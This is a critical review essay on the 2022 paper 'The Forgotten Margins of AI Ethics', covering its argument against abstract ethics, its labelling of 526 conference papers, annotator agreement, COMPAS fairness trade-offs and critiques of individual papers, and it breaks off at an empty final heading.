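# "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics": a 2022 review of AI ethics research and the responses to it

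## The paper and its argument against abstract ethics

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* is a 2022 review of research on artificial intelligence (AI) ethics by Abeba Birhane, Elayne Ruane and five co-authors. They read four years of papers from the field's two main conferences and concluded that most of them, however good their aims, dealt only shallowly with the harm that AI does to marginalised groups (people disadvantaged by social structures, for example because of their race, gender or class). They urged researchers to start from real systems and the people who live with them, and to ask how history and unequal power shape the results.

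Birhane, a cognitive scientist then at the Mozilla Foundation and University College Dublin, was already known for a study of racist and misogynistic labels in large image datasets. That study led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to withdraw one of the datasets. The co-authors worked in computer science, engineering and philosophy. They presented the review in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, one of the two conferences whose papers they had criticised.

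FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society, both began in 2018, when FAccT was called FAT*. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, is a society of computer scientists, and AAAI is the corresponding society for AI researchers. Both conferences publish work on AI ethics, a field that covers fairness, accountability, bias and justice in AI systems and deals mostly with harms that already occur. Birhane and colleagues treated the two conferences as representative of the field because its researchers gather there to debate and publish their newest work. That is reasonable for computer scientists, who publish mainly at conferences, but less so for the rest of the field, since several of the works that Birhane and colleagues hold up as models are books, which a count of conference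 papers leaves out.

"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" divides the field into three overlapping strands. The first draws on canonical Western philosophy, including deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and consequentialism (which judges them by results). The paper says this strand can drift, and gives speculation about threats from superintelligence as an example. The second uses mathematics and statistics. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, turned the US employment regulator's "80% rule" into a formal measure of bias. Under that rule, a hiring test looks suspect if one group passes at less than four fifths of another group's rate. Selbst, boyd and colleagues discuss this case in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). The third strand is the critical study of data and algorithms, which includes Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* (2019). Benjamin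 coined the phrase "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, and denies that discriminatory "glitches" in software are mistakes, as The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology* recounts.

Birhane and colleagues favour the critical strand because they consider it the most likely to help people at the margins. Their argument for it is conceptual, since they do not sort the papers they counted into the three strands.

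### The argument and its supports

Set out as premises and a conclusion, which the authors do not quite do themselves, the argument runs like this:

1. Ethical theory in the Western canon looks for principles that hold whatever the time, place or culture, and mathematical definitions of fairness do much the same.
2. AI systems fail in particular places, and mostly harm people who are already at a disadvantage.
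3. Nobody can see who suffers that harm, or why, without knowing the history and power relations of the place.
4. So ethics that leaves out context misses the harm. It may even lend cover to it, because a system that passes an abstract test looks like a problem solved.

"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" also argues that the canon takes a straight, white, Western man as the standard human being and treats his viewpoint as universal. It points instead to Black feminism, care ethics, and Asian and African traditions, which more often begin from everyday problems and from oppression.

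"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" relies on well-known studies for its claim about who gets hurt. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, from the first FAccT conference, found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. Virginia Eubanks documented how automated welfare decisions harmed the poor, and Safiya Noble documented how search engines harmed the image of women of colour. These studies show that such harm is real and recurrent. But because the researchers went looking for it, their work can't show what share of all AI failures falls on marginalised groups.

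The most detailed support comes from Selbst and colleagues, several of whom had worked on fair machine learning. Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box, defined only by its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of courts or labour markets, not of the software inside them. They describe five "abstraction traps".

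The framing trap is to model only part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a program scores defendants for a judge who decides on bail, and its makers guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some level if the court uses their cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. Judges follow such advice only some of the time. When a judge departs from it, the effective cut-offs change and the guarantee weakens. If the departures are biased, the guarantee may not hold at all.

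In the portability trap, designers reuse a tool from one setting in another. The same classifier can seem suitable for predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee, though even two court districts may differ in what fairness requires. The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. The formulas can conflict, and procedure also matters in US law. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a measure based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two.

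The ripple effect trap is to forget that a new tool changes the setting where it is used. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A court may also come to care more about locking people up and less about rehabilitation, simply because dangerousness now has a score. The solutionism trap, the last one, is to start from the technology and never ask whether anyone should build it.

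Selbst and colleagues take a milder position on abstraction than the one Birhane and colleagues cite them to defend. They would keep abstraction but want researchers to widen its boundaries to include at least one technical and one social element, and they admit that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. They also call most individual papers on fair machine learning "excellent on their own terms".

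In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, Pratyusha Kalluri proposed that people stop asking whether AI is good or fair and ask how it shifts power. Birhane and colleagues draw on this to judge ethical work by whether it moves power towards the least powerful and improves their material conditions. This test identifies problems that fairness measures miss. For example, a fraud detector at a welfare office could be equally accurate for every group and still give the office more power over all its claimants.

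Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised a historical version of the worry. Birhane and colleagues credit his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* with the claim that the computer has been a "fundamentally conservative force", and give banking as the example. Both the phrase and the example appear in a later interview with MIT's student newspaper, ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985). The book does contain the idea, though. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes a passage from it on how computers arrived in time to "entrench and stabilize social and political structures" that might otherwise have changed or fallen.

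Weizenbaum helped design a computer system for Bank of America around 1960, when banks had to process many more cheques as the population grew. He told ben-Aaron that without computers, the banks might have had to decentralise or regionalise, a social invention that the technical one made unnecessary. He came closer still to the argument about context when he said in the same interview that a scientist in an "abstract ideal society" could plead ignorance of how people would use an invention, but that in the actual society of 1985 it was obvious that the military would take it up.

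The other historical case is the Kansas City police, who from the 1960s used a computer for planning, including where to send officers. The review's source is Charlton McIlwain's history *Black Software*. An excerpt from McIlwain's work on Bunk, *The 1960s Experiment That Created Today's Biased Police Surveillance*, traces the story to President Johnson's crime commission, which turned to computing after the Watts uprising in Los Angeles. Saul Gass, a mathematician at IBM, led the commission's technology task force and developed the Police Beat Algorithm, a method for dividing a city into patrol areas and assigning officers and equipment to them. Kansas City began using the algorithm in 1968, according to Criminal Legal News. The city's ALERT computer system went live that July, after unrest in which police killed six unarmed people, according to *Nervous System*, a column by the consultancy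 BRG.

Such a system risks creating a loop in which recorded crime decides where officers patrol, officers record more crime where they patrol, and the new records justify the next deployment. In a segregated city, this can lead to heavier policing of Black residents even if the patrol plan doesn't use race. A Kansas City Police Department booklet on the later ALERT II system gives an idea of the data. Its sample reports count radio calls by beat and hour, and offences by area. Race is one of the fields that can narrow a search by name. By 1973 the department was using ALERT II to map past robberies and predict new ones, according to Mic's *Slacker's Syllabus*.

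Birhane and colleagues call the result "particularly devastating" for Black residents but give no figures for stops or arrests before and after. The department's booklet was unlikely to include such figures, since it opens with the police chief crediting ALERT II with an efficiency gain of at least 20%.

### Insufficient, or harmful?

"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" calls abstraction vital in fields such as mathematics and art, where it brings out patterns, and accepts that the line between abstract and concrete is often blurred. But it doubts whether abstraction suits the ethics of AI. Yet some of the paper's best evidence depends on abstraction. Buolamwini and Gebru could expose the problem with face analysis only by reducing faces to categories and mistakes to rates, and then comparing the rates. Birhane and colleagues warn that the privileged may find it convenient to treat fairness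 as "a number in a table", but in this case such numbers embarrassed the companies.

A universal principle also doesn't have to ignore circumstances. Consequentialists judge every case by its results, so they have to find out what happens to the defendants before they can judge a bail algorithm.

Philosophers have debated idealised theory for decades, and the standard defence of it is John Rawls's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls worked out principles for a society whose members all comply with them, because he thought this was the only way to understand the injustices of real societies systematically. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a gap in error rates can't be judged unfair without a standard of fairness. In her 1987 essay *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics*, Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves things out, from idealisation, which assumes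 things that are false, for example that everyone is independent and fully rational. Abstraction can't be a fault in itself, because all reasoning leaves things out.

The best reply is probably Charles Mills's, in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). Mills accepted O'Neill's distinction and the use of abstraction, but objected to theories that imagine a society without oppression and then treat the real one as a small departure from it. Such theories do little to help repair racial injustice, because they hardly mention race, and the omission suits those who benefit from that injustice. Mills wanted different abstractions, such as patriarchy and white supremacy, that describe what ideal theory omits. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton brought the dispute to machine learning at AIES in 2020, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They argued that researchers who simply try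 to close the gap between the real world and a statistically equal one can choose misguided remedies, because they ignore how the gap arose, who is responsible for it and what the remedy will do.

Mills's version of the argument against abstract ethics seems stronger than the review's. Birhane and colleagues need abstractions too, such as "structural oppression" and "power asymmetry", to show what individual harmful systems have in common. Their real complaint is that researchers leave out the wrong things when they abstract. Selbst and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from an engineering perspective.

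On this reading, it is hard to deny that abstract analysis is insufficient. The bail example is almost enough to show this without statistics, because a guarantee about a score doesn't guarantee what happens to defendants. The further claim that abstract analysis does harm is causal, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The review's best evidence concerns "debiasing". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words, mostly hid the bias without removing it, so a fix can appear to work when it has failed. Birhane and colleagues suggest that this illusion also discourages work on the deeper causes. That is plausible, but they cite no institution that kept a harmful system because it had passed a fairness test.

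Weizenbaum's example of the banks doesn't fill the gap because it is a guess about what might have happened otherwise, but the Kansas City example comes closer. Gass framed the beat algorithm partly as a question of how to divide a city "equitably", and Criminal Legal News describes the outcome as a scientific-seeming rationale for sending more police into Black and brown neighbourhoods. But those neighbourhoods already had aggressive policing. Birhane and colleagues don't compare Kansas City with a similar city that had no computer, which would help show what the algorithm added.

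## The count of 526 conference papers

To find out how common abstract ethics is among researchers, Birhane and colleagues collected all 535 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and analysed 526 of them. They don't explain why they dropped the other nine, though they mention that some papers did not fit their labels.

They read the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion of each paper, and skipped the sections in between. They then labelled it, following guidelines that they had written together and revised as they went along. Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers. (In another passage Birhane and colleagues write that every paper had two annotators, but the 91% is more specific and probably right.)

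### The labels

Concreteness has two values, concrete and abstract. A paper is concrete if its authors tie ethics to an existing application, particular people or the circumstances of a particular culture. It is abstract if they discuss fairness, harm, risk or bias without that context. Signs of an abstract paper include universal principles, thought experiments, if-then statements and a mainly mathematical treatment.

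The disparity label is about disparate impact, meaning harm or benefit that falls unequally on different groups. It has five values:

- Strong: the authors' main purpose is to expose or tackle disparate impact.
- Medium: they deal with it substantially, for example by analysing "protected attributes" such as race, but their main purpose is something else.
- Weak: they mention it, perhaps in passing, and go no further.
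- Agnostic: they mention no impact of algorithmic systems on people or groups.
- Inadequate: they treat disparate impact naively, or their work may add to it. One example is an algorithm for identifying gang crime whose designers ignore what it might do to the people it marks as gang members.

Annotators rate only strong, medium and weak papers for explicitness. A paper is explicit if it names the groups that suffer, and the annotator records those groups. It is implicit if it discusses harm without naming anyone in particular.

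Suppose two researchers publish a method for approving loans. In the abstract, they describe an algorithm that keeps the approval rates of "group A" and "group B" close together. In the introduction, they say that automated lending can disadvantage minorities, and then they state a theorem. Halfway through the paper, they test the algorithm on real mortgage records and report how Black and Latino applicants fare, and in the conclusion they discuss the algorithm's speed.

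An annotator might start with concreteness. The parts she reads mention no lender, product in use or actual group, and the treatment is mostly mathematical, so she rates the paper abstract. For disparity, she finds only one sentence about minorities, which suggests a rating of weak. She could argue for medium, because the algorithm's purpose is to equalise approval rates, but say she settles on weak. She also rates the paper implicit, because "minorities" doesn't identify a particular group. The results for Black and Latino applicants don't affect her ratings, because they are in a section she skips. If those results had been in the abstract, she might have rated the same research concrete, medium and explicit.

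### The results

Of the 526 papers, 272 (52%) were concrete. The share was 58% at FAccT and 47.6% at AIES. Across both conferences, it rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021.

On disparity, 40% of the papers were agnostic, 31% weak and 17% medium. The counts in Birhane and colleagues' charts imply that another 47 papers (9%) were strong and 14 (3%) inadequate. From 2018 to 2021, the share of agnostic papers fell from 61% to 29%, while the combined share of medium and strong papers rose from 12% to 37%. Birhane and colleagues say this may be the beginning of a trend.

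Authors who paid more attention to disparate impact named the people affected more often. They did so in 89% of strong papers and 76% of medium ones, but 62% of weak papers named nobody. (The chart shows 104 of 164 weak papers, which is closer to 63%.) The annotators found named groups in 169 papers, about a third of the sample. Race came up in 102 papers, gender in 89, age, the third most common, in 14, and disability in five.

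Most entries on that list are attributes, such as race and age, rather than communities. A paper that compares risk scores by race would seem to qualify for the explicit label as easily as one based on interviews with the defendants.

### The trend at each conference

Birhane and colleagues also give the concrete and agnostic shares for each conference and year:

| Year | AIES papers | AIES concrete | AIES agnostic | FAccT papers | FAccT concrete | FAccT agnostic |
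|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 81 | 38% | 70% | 16 | 56% | 12% |
| 2019 | 68 | 51% | 61% | 41 | 49% | 32% |
| 2020 | 71 | 32% | 39% | 69 | 68% | 28% |
| 2021 | 99 | 64% | 34% | 81 | 54% | 22% |

The rise in concrete papers looks much less steady by conference than in the totals. Between 2020 and 2021, the concrete share doubled at AIES, from 32% to 64%, and fell at FAccT, from 68% to 54%. AIES had 40 more concrete papers than the year before and FAccT had three fewer, so the whole increase came from AIES. FAccT ended the four years roughly where it began. The AIES share had dropped sharply in 2020, which would have suggested at the time that AIES was becoming more abstract, so one year's rise there is weak evidence of a lasting change.

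The evidence for a fall in agnostic papers is stronger. Their share dropped every year at AIES and from 2019 onwards at FAccT. FAccT's share was higher in 2021 than in 2018, but the 2018 figure is based on two papers out of 16, so relabelling one would move it by six percentage points. The published proceedings for that year, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), contain only 17 papers, two of which are one-page abstracts.

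FAccT's share of the papers also grew, from about a sixth in 2018 to nearly half in 2021. Because a smaller share of its papers were agnostic to begin with, this growth alone would have lowered the overall agnostic share slightly. If AIES had still supplied five sixths of the papers in 2021, the agnostic share would have been about 32% instead of 29%.

Birhane and colleagues count 81 AIES papers for 2018, the baseline year, a figure that almost certainly includes student abstracts. AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) lists 61 papers, and AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018) reports that the conference had 20 places for students, who could each publish an abstract of their thesis work. Together these make 81. *AIES 2018*, a page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists 57 papers and 19 two-page student abstracts. For 2019, Birhane and colleagues count 68 papers, while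 dblp's *AIES 2019* has 69 full papers and another 19 student abstracts. They seem to have left out most of the student abstracts that year, although they cite one, by Alan Mishler, among the papers they studied.

A two-page student abstract has little room to discuss who might suffer from a system, so including these abstracts may make 2018 look worse than it was. But they can't explain the whole change. Even if all 20 were agnostic, so were 37 of the other 61 papers (61%), compared with 34% in 2021.

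The concrete and agnostic shares don't reliably move in opposite directions, which is more awkward for the argument against abstraction. If researchers need context to see harm, concrete papers should deal with disparate impact more often than abstract ones. Yet from 2019 to 2020, AIES papers became much more abstract and much less likely to be agnostic. FAccT papers changed in the same way a year later, though by less. When the concrete share at AIES doubled in 2021, the agnostic share fell by only five percentage points.

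These figures are for whole conferences, so they don't show what is true of individual papers. Birhane and colleagues had the labels to work that out, but they don't report how many of their concrete papers were strong or medium. That number would have been the most direct test of their argument available from the count.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two people who label papers at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

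κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Birhane and colleagues report 0.93 for concreteness, 0.91 for disparity and 0.92 for explicitness.

For example, 52% of the papers were concrete and 48% abstract. If both annotators used the labels in those proportions, they would by chance both choose "concrete" for 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27 of the papers and both choose "abstract" for 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so the expected agreement (p_e) is about 0.50. A kappa of 0.93 for concreteness then means that the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.50 + 0.93 × 0.50, or about 0.965. About 479 papers (91% of 526) had two annotators, who therefore disagreed on about 17 of them.

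Under the same assumption, chance agreement for disparity, which has five values, would be about 0.30. The annotators would then have agreed on about 94% of the papers and disagreed on about 30 of them.

That is remarkably little disagreement about questions such as whether a discussion is "substantial". The invented loan paper could have been labelled weak or medium, and real papers must often have been just as hard to place. Perhaps the guidelines were very clear, the annotators thought very much alike, or they discussed the doubtful cases before calculating kappa. Birhane and colleagues call the annotators independent, but they don't specify whether kappa describes the labels before or after any discussion. If it describes the labels after discussion, it is much weaker evidence that another team would label the papers the same way.

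Even perfect agreement on the first labels would show only that the annotators were consistent. People who share a view of what counts as taking disparate impact seriously will label papers alike, whether or not that view is right. A more informative test would be to give the guidelines to people who doubt the argument, such as researchers who wrote some of the abstract papers, and check whether they assign the same labels.

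### What the labels measure

Part of the result follows from the definitions. A mainly mathematical treatment counts towards "abstract", so a conference that accepts many papers on fairness algorithms will tend to look abstract, regardless of whether those algorithms help anyone. A discussion of specific groups counts towards both "concrete" and "explicit", so those labels overlap. Birhane and colleagues call it "somewhat expected" that strong papers name groups most often.

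The agnostic label is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more here because the label covers 213 papers. By definition, it is for papers that mention no impact on anyone. But in presenting the results, Birhane and colleagues describe agnostic papers as ones that mention no *disparate* impact. A paper on self-driving cars that endanger all pedestrians equally wouldn't be agnostic by the definition, because it discusses harm to people, but it wouldn't be weak either, because it doesn't discuss unequal harm. It is hard to believe that 213 papers from ethics conferences mention no effect on people at all, so the annotators probably labelled such papers agnostic.

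"Inadequate" fits oddly with the other four disparity values. Those range from a great deal of attention to none, while "inadequate" judges quality, partly on moral grounds, since its definition includes "anti-equity" work. Birhane and colleagues added it partway through, after noticing recurring themes, and they don't mention rechecking the papers they had already labelled. But it covers only 14 papers, so it barely affects the percentages.

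Skipping the middle sections probably pushed some papers towards the labels agnostic, weak or implicit. The choice is defensible, because authors usually put what they consider important at the beginning and the end, and a group that appears only in a table of results may well be marginal to the paper. But some papers appeared only as abstracts, with no introduction or conclusion to read. In a call for papers for the 2020 conference, _ACM FAT* Final CfP + Tutorials, CRAFT Tracks & More_, Michael Veale explained that authors could choose to have only an abstract appear in the proceedings, after the same peer review as everyone else. Eight of the 69 papers in dblp's _FAT* 2020_ and 11 of the 71 in dblp's *AIES 2020* are one-page abstracts, a total of 19 of the 140 papers for the year. Birhane and colleagues don't mention whether they looked for the full versions.

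Birhane and colleagues accept that an either/or label for concreteness is crude, and they try to compensate by looking closely at how researchers have discussed COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They also admit that some papers didn't fit the scheme, such as a 2019 FAccT paper by Severin Engelmann and colleagues on how China's social credit system defines good and bad behaviour and attaches material rewards to it. Birhane's team found this work "compelling" but could not translate it into the usual terms of fairness research.

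This admission seems more important than Birhane and colleagues suggest. A study of how a government sorts its citizens into good and bad is a study of power, and they want more such studies. They had trouble labelling it because their scheme measures attention to unequal harm between groups, whereas a state can have too much power over everyone. None of the labels records whether authors discuss power or history, yet Birhane and colleagues infer from the number of agnostic and weak papers that much of the field's work lacks historical context. That may well be true, but they did not count the papers that lack it, and some of the strong papers may lack it too.

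### Does "shallow" follow?

Agnostic and weak papers make up 377 of the 526, or 72%, and this majority is the main numerical basis for the review's conclusion that the field deals shallowly with marginalised groups. But counting the agnostic papers is justified only if every AI ethics paper should address disparate impact. Birhane and colleagues think every paper should, because in their view marginalised people suffer most when algorithms fail.

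AIES has always covered more than that. AI Matters reported that its first programme had separate chairs for jobs, law, philosophy and AI. The papers included one on intellectual property rights in AI creations, one on the moral status of intelligent machines, and one by Ryan Carey on whether an AI system would obey an instruction to shut down. A paper on intellectual property that doesn't mention race may have missed something, but it seems odd to call it a shallow treatment of race.

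A more lenient test excludes the agnostic papers. Of the 299 papers labelled strong, medium or weak, 164 (55%) were weak, so a slight majority were still shallow. That no longer seems to be true for 2021, when 37% of all papers were medium or strong and 29% were agnostic, which leaves about 34% that were weak or inadequate. Researchers who brought up disparate impact that year were therefore slightly more likely than not to deal with it substantially. In 2018, by the same calculation, only 12% of papers were medium or strong, while about 27% were weak or inadequate.

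## The close readings and the recommendations

The count measures how often authors overlooked unequal harm. To show what their papers got wrong as a result, Birhane and colleagues examine individual papers, most of which cite a news investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10, and US judges use the scores when they decide on bail and sentences. Northpointe, now part of the company equivant, developed it.

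### COMPAS and the conflict between definitions of fairness

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where courts used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. For 7,214 defendants of all races, they could compare the prediction with what happened. The first row of this table follows from their counts, and they report the other three themselves:

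| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them. Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups, relying on the kind of figure in the last row, because a medium or high score meant much the same for either group. ProPublica replied that this was how the scores looked to judges, the tool's customers, and that they looked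 very different to defendants, especially those the tool had wrongly marked as future criminals.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In group A, it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 don't, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who don't reoffend. In group B, it flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend and 8 don't, so it wrongly flags only 10% of the 80 people who don't reoffend.

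The general rule is

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = c × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, c is the share of reoffenders that the tool catches, and v is the share of its flags that are right. If c and v are the same for both groups, the group with the higher p has the higher rate of wrong flags. The designers could even this out by wrongly flagging 32 people in B, which is 40% of its non-reoffenders. But then only 12 of B's 44 flags (27%) would be right, and a judge ought to take a flag much less seriously for B than for A. The only ways out are for the groups to reoffend at the same rate or for the tool never to flag anyone wrongly.

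This conflict prompted a wave of technical papers on how to measure bias, reduce it and trade one kind of fairness against another. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that many of these papers used ProPublica's dataset to test their methods.

### What the COMPAS papers left out

Birhane and colleagues complain that many of these papers tried to make the prediction fairer without asking where the data came from. Nobody observes reoffending directly, and the dataset records only arrests. If 50 people in each group reoffended but police arrested all 50 in A and only 20 in B, the data would look the same as in the example above. A researcher who adjusted the tool would then be treating a difference in policing as a difference in conduct.

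"The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" also argues that the researchers should have asked what reoffending means in a society that expects it more of some people than of others, and whether better predictions help the people they are about. It argues that tweaking algorithms that predict reoffending helps keep a punitive system going and crowds out other questions, such as how to help people rejoin society after prison.

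An error in the dataset gives the complaint some support. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the reoffending rate in ProPublica's two-year file is 45.1%, when it should be 36.2%. The error hardly changes the rates of wrong flags and missed reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it does change the share of flags that are right, which was central to Northpointe's defence. Researchers who used the file without correcting it repeated the error.

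It is unclear how common the fault is. Birhane and colleagues write that "many" papers went no further than a shallow mention of the investigation or its data, and that "most" didn't ask what reoffending means, but they give no count of either. They list 14 papers as examples of those that cite ProPublica. Going by their titles, one is about AI in India, one about forensic DNA software and one about hiring. Another is *Gender Shades*, which they praise elsewhere as landmark work. Papers on such subjects have little reason to do more than mention COMPAS in passing. Fogliato and colleagues had made much the same complaint a year earlier, writing that researchers often overlook bias in the training data, so the fault was at least familiar to people in the field, though they didn't measure how common it was either.

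A close reading can't supply that number, but it can show how an omission changes the value of a particular result. The review's main example does this rather well, though not quite for the reasons the review gives.

Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, devised a test of whether a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) is fair to two groups. In the version they tried, a classifier is fair if people whose true outcome is positive get the same average score in both groups. The test measures how far the data points would have to move for the classifier to meet this standard, and rejects the classifier if that distance is too large to be due to chance. The team trained classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict violent reoffending and compared Black and white defendants. The test rejected a wide range of classifiers, which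 passed only when the team constrained them so heavily that they were no longer very accurate.

Birhane and colleagues object that Taskesen's team ignored the system in which such classifiers operate and presented decades-old practices as new. They also object to a closing warning that "vicious inspectors" might misuse the test, because it suggests the danger lies in bad individuals rather than in the everyday working of the courts.

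Taskesen and colleagues could answer some of this from their own text. They name "historically biased human decisions that accumulate over centuries" as a source of bias, and they advise against treating a pass as a certificate. They also list among their test's limitations that it assumes "absolute trust" in the recorded outcomes. But they treat this as a technical problem, like missing data, and never connect it with policing. On COMPAS data, a classifier could pass because it is fair when measured by arrests, even though it is unfair when measured by offences.

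Their choice of standard also matters because, if the positive outcome is reoffending, the test covers only people who did reoffend. A classifier could then pass while wrongly flagging far more Black than white defendants who didn't reoffend, the disparity ProPublica originally complained about. Taskesen's team derived a stricter test that covers both outcomes but didn't use it in the COMPAS experiment. I think attention to context should catch faults like these, and they are more serious than the word "vicious".

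Fogliato and colleagues studied how well arrests track offences, a question Taskesen's team left out. They examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each person was either Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape.

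Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato's team suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

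Arrest records for violent crime in these states would therefore tend to understate offending by Black people compared with white people. A reader who knew only that police target Black neighbourhoods would probably have guessed the opposite. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities do face a higher risk of arrest. Birhane and colleagues insist that context matters, and it does here, but it took a large statistical study to find the direction of its effect. They give the study qualified praise for discussing neglected victims and segregated areas, and fault it for not tracing the history of anti-Black violence and surveillance in Memphis.

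They also commend *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, for which Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) worked with community organisers on a kit for questioning public technology. The paper mentions risk assessment in a list of biased systems at the start of its introduction, which again shows that a brief mention needn't be a fault.

### Two papers labelled "inadequate"

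Birhane and colleagues labelled 14 papers inadequate, meaning naive about unequal harm or likely to add to it, and named two of them. Both were published before the review but already dealt with some of its objections.

Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a system for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanour cases. The office wanted to offer social services instead of the usual sentence to people with repeated cases, but its staff had too little time to prepare a plan once a new case arrived. The system predicts who will have a new case or jail booking within six months, so that staff can prepare plans for 150 people in advance. Of the 150 people it ranked highest in January 2017, 109 (73%) had a new case or jail booking within six months, compared with 4.4% of everyone in the pool.

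Hispanic people were under-represented among the 150. Rodolfa's team showed that the office could correct this by using a different cut-off for each group, which would lower the share of correct predictions by only two percentage points.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the team's good intentions and "healthy discussion on equity". But they object that the team barely considered how the predictions would affect dealings between the institution and the person, especially from that person's point of view. They argue that such work risks becoming anti-Black without an account of the racism in US criminal justice.

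Rodolfa and colleagues did write about over-policing in communities of colour, and they call arrest a "highly imperfect" proxy for crime. They explain that this matters less for their purpose because the office needs to know who will come back, whether or not the arrest is fair. The office uses a plan only if the person does come back, so a plan made for someone flagged by mistake goes unused. They also discuss stigma and the danger of the wrong agency getting hold of the system.

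The point about the person's own view holds up better. Rodolfa's team settled what would count as fair in conversations with the City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes these people, and they describe no conversations with anyone it had prosecuted. They assume that the extra attention will benefit defendants, though they want the office to test this regularly. The options include conditional plea agreements, which a defendant may not see as a benefit. This is a real gap, but "inadequate" seems harsh for a project that tries to get people out of the cycle of arrest and jail, an aim close to what Birhane and colleagues want researchers to think about.

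The other paper, *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018), is theoretical. It models college applicants from two groups whose levels of preparation differ in average or spread. An exam gives the college a noisy measure of each applicant's ability. Admitted students then get grades, which are another noisy measure, and an employer uses everything it knows, including the student's group, to decide whom to hire.

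Kannan and colleagues ask whether the college can give equally able students the same chance of being admitted and then hired, whatever their group, and whether it can leave employers with no reason to take group into account. Using the same exam cut-off for everyone doesn't guarantee either, because an employer will still expect higher grades from members of a group that was less well prepared on average. The college can achieve both goals by withholding grades and setting a high enough cut-off. But if it reports informative grades and employers differ in how good a candidate must be, the only way to achieve either goal is to admit nobody.

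Birhane and colleagues quote the limitations section, where Kannan and colleagues state that they don't try to correct "the historical forces" behind the groups' differences. They call the model "historyless" and say it assumes that past inequity is irrelevant to affirmative action. That misreads Kannan and colleagues, who begin with unequal access to schooling and explain that correcting for it would take a different model, in which college changes what students can do. They add that one might reasonably want the disadvantaged group to have the better chance. Their results also don't favour colour-blind admissions, which they show can lead employers to discriminate later.

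They also admit that both of their goals are compatible with hiring very few people from one group, which leads to a stronger objection. A college that followed their positive result would hide its grades and set a high cut-off, and the cut-off would shut out most of the group that had worse schools. Their analysis sets aside the history that determines which group bears this burden.

### Acting on the recommendations

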